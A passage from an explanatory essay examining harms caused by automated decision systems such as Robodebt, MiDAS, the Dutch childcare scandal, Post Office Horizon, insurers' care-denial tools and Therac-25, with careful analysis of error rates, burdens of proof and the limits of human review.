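The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The refunds covered any debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and some people really had been overpaid, so these figures don't show how much of the debt was false. The department never achieved the savings it had promised, because it had overestimated the debts and had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff when the online system failed.

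The Royal Commission heard evidence that the scheme was a factor in at least three suicides, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, and Holmes was confident there had been others. "A factor" is a weaker finding than a sole cause, and a royal commission is not a coroner's court. But Holmes also wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them", as quoted in Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

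By July 2017 the minister responsible for Human Services, Alan Tudge, knew of two suicides in which the families had identified the scheme as a factor. The Royal Commission criticised him for not ordering a comprehensive review. Tudge denied that he had been indifferent, and said that the department routinely investigated suicides linked to its payments. Those investigations looked at how staff had handled the individual case, and did not lead either department to examine how the scheme calculated debts.

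### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The $47 million system processed claims and looked for fraud. For almost two years it could also decide, with no person involved, that a claimant had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight.

#### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

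Michigan made nearly the same arithmetical mistake as Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed unemployment benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, is laid off, and claims benefits for the other nine. Spread over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the worker appears to have concealed a job while claiming benefits.

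Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, point to a major failure when the agency imported data into MiDAS. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Even a real overpayment isn't fraud unless the claimant meant to deceive, and wage records can't show intent. Claimants who later sued alleged that the system sent them an automated questionnaire and treated a missing or unsatisfactory answer as grounds for a fraud finding. They had ten days to reply. The penalty could be as much as four times the overpayment. If the laid-off worker had received $300 a week for nine weeks, the agency could demand the $2,700 back plus a $10,800 penalty.

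In April 2016, Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had not given people accused of fraud proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

#### What the 93 per cent covers

Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93 per cent. That figure comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The state found no fraud in 20,965 of these, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) describes 93 per cent as the rate for "auto-adjudicated" cases, which the computer decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*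 (2017) gives interim results for a second group, in which the computer had identified the case but staff had some involvement. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final results.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Share reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% | Associated Press |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
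| All fraud penalties that people had not appealed | More than 62,000 | About 70% | WKAR |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. Their involvement may have helped, but the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Nearly half of the findings in the second group still failed on review, which is a poor result for cases that an employee had supposedly dealt with.

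The agency's reasons for those reversals help explain this. In 72 per cent of the cases, it had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without the reversals for averaging, the rate in the second group would have been about 13 per cent. An employee who applied the averaging rule correctly would have reached the same wrong answer as the program.

A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. In the averaging cases, the agency dropped the finding unless the employer could provide wages for each week, and it was often difficult to get employers to do so. The 93 per cent is best read as the share of automated accusations that the state couldn't support once it took back the burden of proof.

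#### Who gained from the errors

Penalties and interest went into a state fund. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that they had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. An agency that collects penalties on false findings has less financial reason to look for errors, though these figures don't show that anyone built MiDAS to raise money from innocent people. The pressure for a review came largely from outside the agency, including from Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan.

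The final review led to refunds of $20.8 million. Many people whose cases the agency reversed had never paid anything, and in the interim results it owed refunds in only 13 per cent of reversals. A fraud finding could harm even people who had paid nothing, because the state also brought criminal charges against some claimants. It dropped those charges in July 2017.

The agency said it had stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and that trained staff now made them all. But John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal organisation in Detroit, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

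### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefit. It demanded that they repay the benefit in full, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials made most of the accusations themselves, but a program helped them choose which parents to examine.

From 2013 the administration used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Officials manually checked the applications with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the administration had also kept records of people's second nationalities that it no longer needed.

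A high score exposed people to a process in which a small mistake, rather than the score itself, could create a ruinous debt. The state paid part of the cost of childcare and parents had to pay the rest. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000, receive €10,000 from the state, and be able to prove that it had paid €1,800 of its €2,000 share, but not the other €200. A proportionate rule might have cost the parents a few hundred euros, but the administration read the law to mean that they had lost their right to any benefit and had to repay all €10,000.

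The law had no hardship clause, and the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the strict reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that officials could have considered proportionality. About 8,000 parents had faced full repayment over errors as minor as a missing signature.

Suspicions of organised fraud led to even harsher treatment. A special team assumed that 80 per cent of the parents connected with a suspect childcare agency were fraudsters, although the administration had no figures to support this. After a tip-off, the team investigated an agency in Eindhoven and visited 16 childminders without finding evidence of fraud. In 2014 it nevertheless classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. They had to prove their innocence to officials who had already assumed they were guilty, and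 getting a decision reversed was close to impossible.

Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence. That ruled out the standard repayment plan, under which people paid what they could for two years and the administration then treated the rest as irrecoverable. A 2016 memo recommended that anyone with a debt above €3,000 should get the label automatically. It is unclear whether officials followed it. If they did, the rule was as crude as any in MiDAS, because it relied on the size of the debt instead of evidence about the parent.

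In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents and recommended compensation. The same year, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, reported that the benefits department was acting unlawfully, but her report didn't change the policy. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

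Not all of the 26,000 parents can have been victims of an algorithm, as they are sometimes described, because the figure covers a period that began eight years before the administration introduced the risk model. There is better evidence that the model selected people for checks in a discriminatory way, and that the all-or-nothing rule and the presumption of guilt caused most of the financial harm.

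### Post Office Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It was ordinary software, supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

Suppose a customer deposits £1,000 and a software error records the deposit twice. The branch has taken in £1,000, but Horizon has recorded £2,000, so the accounts show a £1,000 shortfall even though no money is missing.

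The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls Horizon reported and expected them to make up the difference, which many did with savings or borrowed money. Horizon had agency over people in the sense that a shortfall it reported became a debt unless the subpostmaster could show it was wrong. Subpostmasters often had no way to find the cause of a shortfall, because the evidence of software errors was in technical records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu.

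The prosecutions make the case harder to classify, because Post Office investigators and lawyers, rather than the Horizon software, decided to charge people with crimes. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, without going through the police or the public prosecutor. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

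The law of evidence made this easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome and technically unrealistic. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In a dispute over Horizon, a defendant therefore had to produce evidence of a fault in a system that only the other side could properly access.

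The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Prosecutors had treated a shortfall as a real loss and left the accused to show that no money was missing.

The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Based on evidence from families and survivors, it found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of Horizon. It also found that at least 59 others had considered suicide, ten of whom had attempted it. The report described bankruptcy, illness, broken marriages and hostility from neighbours who believed that the local subpostmaster was a thief.

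An auditor, an investigator, several lawyers and a judge could all review the case against a single subpostmaster. But they generally assumed the shortfall was real, and the legal presumption that computers work correctly gave them little reason to question it. Those at the Post Office and Fujitsu who knew about Horizon's faults did not make sure that the defence and the courts knew about them too.

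## Systems that ration medical and home care

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon took money from people, and a refund is worth having even years late. Other systems decide how much care people get. Their mistakes are harder to put right, because someone who had no help getting out of bed in March can't use the missing hours in September.

Officials and insurers rationed care long before they had computers. Software let them use the records of similar people to predict cheaply how much care a person would need.

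### From an average to a limit

Suppose a program puts five people in the same group because they gave similar answers on a form. They need 20, 25, 30, 35 and 65 hours of help a week, an average of 35. A forecast of 35 hours per person gives the correct total for the group, 175 hours, which is what a budget office wants to know.

Now suppose the state allows each person 35 hours. Four of them have enough. The fifth is 30 hours short every week and can't borrow the 30 hours that three of the others don't need. For each person,

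shortfall = hours needed − hours allowed (or zero, if the allowance is enough).

Errors in the forecast cancel out across the group, but too little care still goes to the people whose needs are furthest above the average, such as someone with a rare condition or several conditions at once.

The outcome is worse if the average is used only as a ceiling. People who need less than 35 hours then get only what they need, so the state pays for 20 + 25 + 30 + 35 + 35 = 145 hours. The 30 hours it saves all come from the person who needed the most help. The forecast is still accurate on average, but every error now leaves someone with too few hours. Whether the fifth person comes to harm depends largely on whether somebody who knows the case can grant the extra hours.

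### Arkansas home care

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for aides to help disabled and elderly people at home. Arkansas's scheme, ARChoices, served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care each person should get. The state then switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor still visited and asked a long list of questions, but a program used the answers and the person's diagnoses to assign them to a group, which determined their hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the formula limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week.

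Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had been using the scheme to pay his parents for 56 hours of care a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. He and six others sued in state court. According to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours to about 32.

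Other figures come from the plaintiffs' side. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025) puts the cuts at 20 to 50 per cent for people with conditions such as quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis. The group's founder, Kevin De Liban, was the plaintiffs' lawyer. In KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, he claims that about half of the people on the scheme lost hours and that the state was trying to save money. The state defended the formula as more consistent than nurses' judgement. That may be true, since two nurses can disagree about the same patient, but a consistent formula can still produce the wrong result for some patients.

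The litigation also exposed coding errors. The Verge reported in 2018 that the program had mishandled cerebral palsy, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people, and that the software vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes-related problems. Correcting these errors would have helped people who had been put in the wrong group, but not someone in the right group who needed far more than the group's fixed hours of care.

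In February 2017 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order. In May 2018 he ruled that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not told the public enough about the change when it adopted the formula, and he barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. That ruling stopped the system, but it concerned neither of the problems described above. The department's *Court Ordered Information* describes both orders.

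The department issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed him five to two because he had told the department to adopt a rule (the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*). The finding against the state was therefore about notice. The size of the cuts is still only alleged, though nobody seems to dispute that there were cuts.

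Arkansas later replaced the formula. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the campaigners' account of 2019 to 2023, claims that the new system classed 30 per cent of people on the scheme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their help before they could appeal. Three people sued. They had appealed immediately and asked to keep their care in the meantime, but the department cut it anyway, and they went without care for several months. The state settled in 2023, and each of them received $120,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

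### Indiana's automated welfare eligibility

Indiana's system was ordinary software that routed documents and tasks, and it did not predict anyone's needs. It cut people off for incomplete paperwork.

In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract, worth more than $1 billion, with a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid. Previously each family had a caseworker in a county office. From October 2007, in the areas that switched, people applied online or by telephone and sent their documents to a central scanning centre. The software put each task in a queue, and whoever was free at a call centre took the next one, so nobody was responsible for a family's whole case.

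Staff could refuse an application for "failure to cooperate" if a document was missing or the applicant missed a telephone interview. A page that the scanning centre had lost looked the same as one the applicant had never sent. If an application needed 20 pages and the centre correctly filed 98 per cent of the pages it received, the chance that all 20 would reach the file was 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so about a third of the people who sent everything would appear not to have cooperated.

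In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before automation. That figure compares the number of denials, not the share of applications denied. The recession brought in more applicants, so some of the rise would have happened without automation.

She also describes the case of Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. The state ended her cover for failure to cooperate. Young died of the cancer in March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. No court found that losing her cover hastened her death, but she spent her last months struggling to pay for medicine she had been entitled to, according to the appeal decision.

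Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009 and brought back local caseworkers. In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court found that the denial notices explained too little to satisfy constitutional due process. Robodebt's debt notices had much the same fault. In a separate case, the court found that IBM had seriously breached its contract, and a judge later awarded $78 million in damages to the state, not to the people it had turned away.

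### nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Just over half of those eligible are in Medicare Advantage, a version that private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Insurers usually require prior authorisation for expensive treatment, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval first.

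Insurers can save money by limiting facility-based rehabilitation after a hospital stay. In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff reviewed 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

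nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. One document in the Senate investigation forecast 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer told the subcommittee that naviHealth had issued a denial on day 17.

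Even an accurate forecast like this can be a bad deadline. If it is the median for similar patients, half of them need longer.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal documents in which naviHealth required staff in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's prediction or risk discipline. One per cent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. If naviHealth measured an employee's average over many patients, one patient could stay longer only if others left early. No court has yet examined this reported target.

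UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says that only medical directors do, following Medicare's criteria, and that the program helps staff and families plan care (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). This could be true, and the program could still have agency over patients if the doctors almost always approved the end date that staff took from its prediction.

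#### What happened to the denial rate

The Senate staff used UnitedHealthcare's own data to calculate the share of prior authorisation requests that it initially denied:

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

These are findings, and the bottom row is striking because 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. But the table covers refusals to admit patients, whereas nH Predict is best known for predicting when patients should leave. A company presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it meant that the program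 decided admissions.

The middle row is even weaker evidence because it includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. A company witness has declared in court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, so something else must account for denials there.

One candidate is other automation. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of an internal committee record "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The company may have been right that its reviewers had been too lenient. An independent doctor could have checked this by rereading a sample of the extra denials, but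 the minutes don't mention one doing so.

CVS, another of the three insurers, had tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals". According to the Senate staff, the company concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS would have preferred to deny. As with Colossus, the insurer chose the settings, and it had a financial reason to worry more about wrong approvals than wrong denials.

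#### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. In a lawsuit filed with others in November 2023, his family alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the nH Predict algorithm, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that a program made them instead.

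The *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to produce the program's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what UnitedHealth wanted from the program without being able to test how good its predictions are.

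No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and gives about December 2027 as the date the case should be ready for trial. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure of their loss is how much members overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review.

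### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The complaint in the Lokken case alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Many articles and posts about the case wrongly present the 90 per cent figure as nH Predict's error rate. If both allegations are right, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and usually two reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

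Much better figures are available for one month. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report from the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. Applied to 10,000 requests:

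1. Insurers deny 1,200.
2. Patients or doctors appeal 216 of these, and the other 984 stand.
3. Insurers reverse 205 of the 216.

The 205 reversals are 95 per cent of the appeals but only 17 per cent of the denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, 17 per cent of denials were wrong. If every one of them was wrong, the figure is 99 per cent. In general:

share of denials that were wrong = (share appealed × share of appeals reversed) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong).

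The last term is missing, and it covers 82 per cent of these insurers' denials. The formula also assumes that every reversed denial was a mistake, though sometimes the doctor has sent in records that were missing the first time, and sometimes the insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying.

Denials that patients never appealed could include many strong cases, because appealing takes energy and these patients have just left hospital. The sickest may have the strongest cases and be the least able to appeal. Overturn rates also vary widely between insurers. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* summarises a companion report in which insurers reversed between 14 and 86 per cent of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals. Insurers with low rates may make far better first decisions, or they may be less willing to reverse them.

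Finding the error rate requires independent reviewers to check a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The Senate staff report recounts that the inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so the figure isn't an estimate for nH Predict, but it is the right kind of measure and is far below 90 per cent.

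None of this excuses the insurers, because in each reversal they accepted that they should cover care they had first refused. The contractor naviHealth denied 14 per cent of requests, against 11 per cent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its appealed denials. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), one from each party, wrote to UnitedHealthcare that it had reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing. Insurers with such high reversal rates have good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

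### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a much simpler program than nH Predict. Cigna keeps a list of which diagnoses justify payment for certain tests and procedures. When a claim comes in, the program checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they don't match, it puts the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is less than a thirtieth of the forty seconds the hypothetical official had to sign each recommendation.

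If the figures are right, human approval here is a formality. More time alone wouldn't fix this, because a doctor who looks only at the same two codes will reach the same answer. The doctor would have to open the patient's records to find out why someone ordered the test.

Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care because the patient has already had the treatment. The second point is fair, but the patient may still get the bill, which makes PxDx closer to the debt systems than to Arkansas's formula. ProPublica also described an internal estimate that only 5 per cent of people would appeal denials for one test that Cigna was considering adding to the system. At that rate, Cigna would learn little about its mistakes from appeals.

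Patients are suing Cigna in a federal court in California over automated denials. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October they asked the court to let them represent three million members. Their claim that the denials were unlawful is still unproven.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. It then began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state a technology company uses AI to review requests for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

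The government had reason to be concerned about these services. The health department's inspector general warned that spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on each request. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care.

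The companies' pay depends on how much they save Medicare, adjusted for measures such as doctors' experience of the process, as TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* explains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, they reveal that the companies keep up to 25 per cent of the savings from each denial, and that Medicare's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". On those terms, refusing a $1,000 procedure could earn a company up to $250 before adjustments. (This kind of contract is also a general way in which organisations pay to have supervision removed.)

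The first independent results cover January to June. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the pilot states with the rest of the country and found that use of the targeted services had fallen by about 20 per cent, and spinal injections by about 15 per cent. Services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so prior authorisation likely caused the drop. But TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The pilot could have stopped fraud, or doctors could have given up asking for treatments their patients needed.

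Reports from patients and doctors suggest that at least some of the missing care was necessary. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a decision on a steroid injection. The contractor refused it, and approval took another four weeks. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that only 62 per cent of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Like an overturn rate, this figure does not measure how many refusals were wrong.

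The delays are better established than wrongful denials, because Medicare has acted on them. It ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). That finding, like the Arkansas one, concerns procedure and not the quality of the reviews.

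### Aged care in Australia

In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, a programme that pays for older people's care in their own homes. An assessor visits and records the person's abilities and circumstances in a form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then applies fixed rules to the answers to assign the person one of eight funding levels, which initially ranged from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

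The design closely resembles Arkansas's. Answers on a form place each person in a group, and the person gets the amount fixed for that group. The top two levels were about A$20,000 a year apart, so a person just below the cutoff for the top level could lose a great deal of help because of one or two answers.

According to press reports from the programme's first months, assessors could not override the level the algorithm set, even if they thought it was plainly too low. Under the previous system they could use their own judgement. An older person can ask for a review, but this puts the work of correcting the mistake on someone who, if the complaint is right, is already getting too little help.

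The government says the tool is a way to ensure that people with similar needs get similar support. Families and care providers allege that it has assigned some very frail people too low a level of support. Letting assessors override the result and record their reasons would help test both claims. If assessors mostly raised the level for the same few conditions, the government would know which rules to fix. If their decisions followed no pattern, it would have better evidence that the old system had been inconsistent.

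## Machines that act on the body: radiation, aircraft and cars

An older Australian whose home care falls short can ask for a review, and a relative may be able to help in the meantime. Nobody can appeal against a burst of radiation or a car that fails to brake. When a system's output is a physical action, harm can come within seconds, and a person can prevent it only if

time before harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

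An organisation can give people earlier warnings or train them to react faster. It can also limit what the machine can do when a sensor fails or an operator makes a mistake, so that safety doesn't depend on someone reacting in time.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation and ran on ordinary software, with no AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

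The machine offered two kinds of treatment. For electron treatment, it sent a weak beam straight at the patient, using magnets to spread it out. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. The great danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, without the target and filter to protect the patient.

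AECL's earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong place. For the Therac-25, AECL dropped many of these and relied on software to do the same checks.

In March 1986, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, this happened:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Most of her patients had X-rays.
2. The program began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
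3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected it and finished the form before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The program missed the change while it was setting the magnets. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray strength.
5. She turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him again.

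The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended amount, delivered in less than a second. The operator, who sat outside the treatment room, didn't know he was in pain because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. He died five months later. Another patient at the hospital received a fatal overdose because of the same fault three weeks after the first accident.

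The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, so operators became more likely to trigger it as they got better at the job. The hospital's physicist and the operator practised until they could reproduce it. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but its hardware interlocks had blown fuses instead of letting the beam through. This suggests that keeping those interlocks would have prevented the Tyler deaths even with the faulty program.

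AECL had earlier warnings. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, it could not reproduce the failure, blamed a switch, and claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused a patient's injuries, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. It had investigated the Ontario accident months earlier. After the Tyler accidents, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. In January 1987 a different software fault overdosed a second patient in Yakima. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection.

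AECL's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, even though it carried nearly all the responsibility for safety, as Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes. This is the simplest kind of risk neglect, because AECL did not look for the risk. The evidence that cost played a part is weaker. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were starting to decide that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense, or to put too much faith in software, but they don't establish which was true of AECL. No official body investigated the accidents, so only partial information about the software's development and management is available, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*.

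### Boeing 737 MAX

Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle a situation the system will meet, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous.

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), wasn't AI either. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which violated a Federal Aviation Administration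 (FAA) requirement, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020).

If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing had set no limit on the number of repetitions, so a pilot who responded to every activation could still lose control if the corrections were too small. For example, if each activation moved the tail by 2.5 degrees and the pilot took back 1.5 degrees, the tail would be four degrees out of position after four rounds.

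Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes repeated nose dives that the pilots eventually couldn't pull out of.

Pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew did this on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew cut the power but then couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

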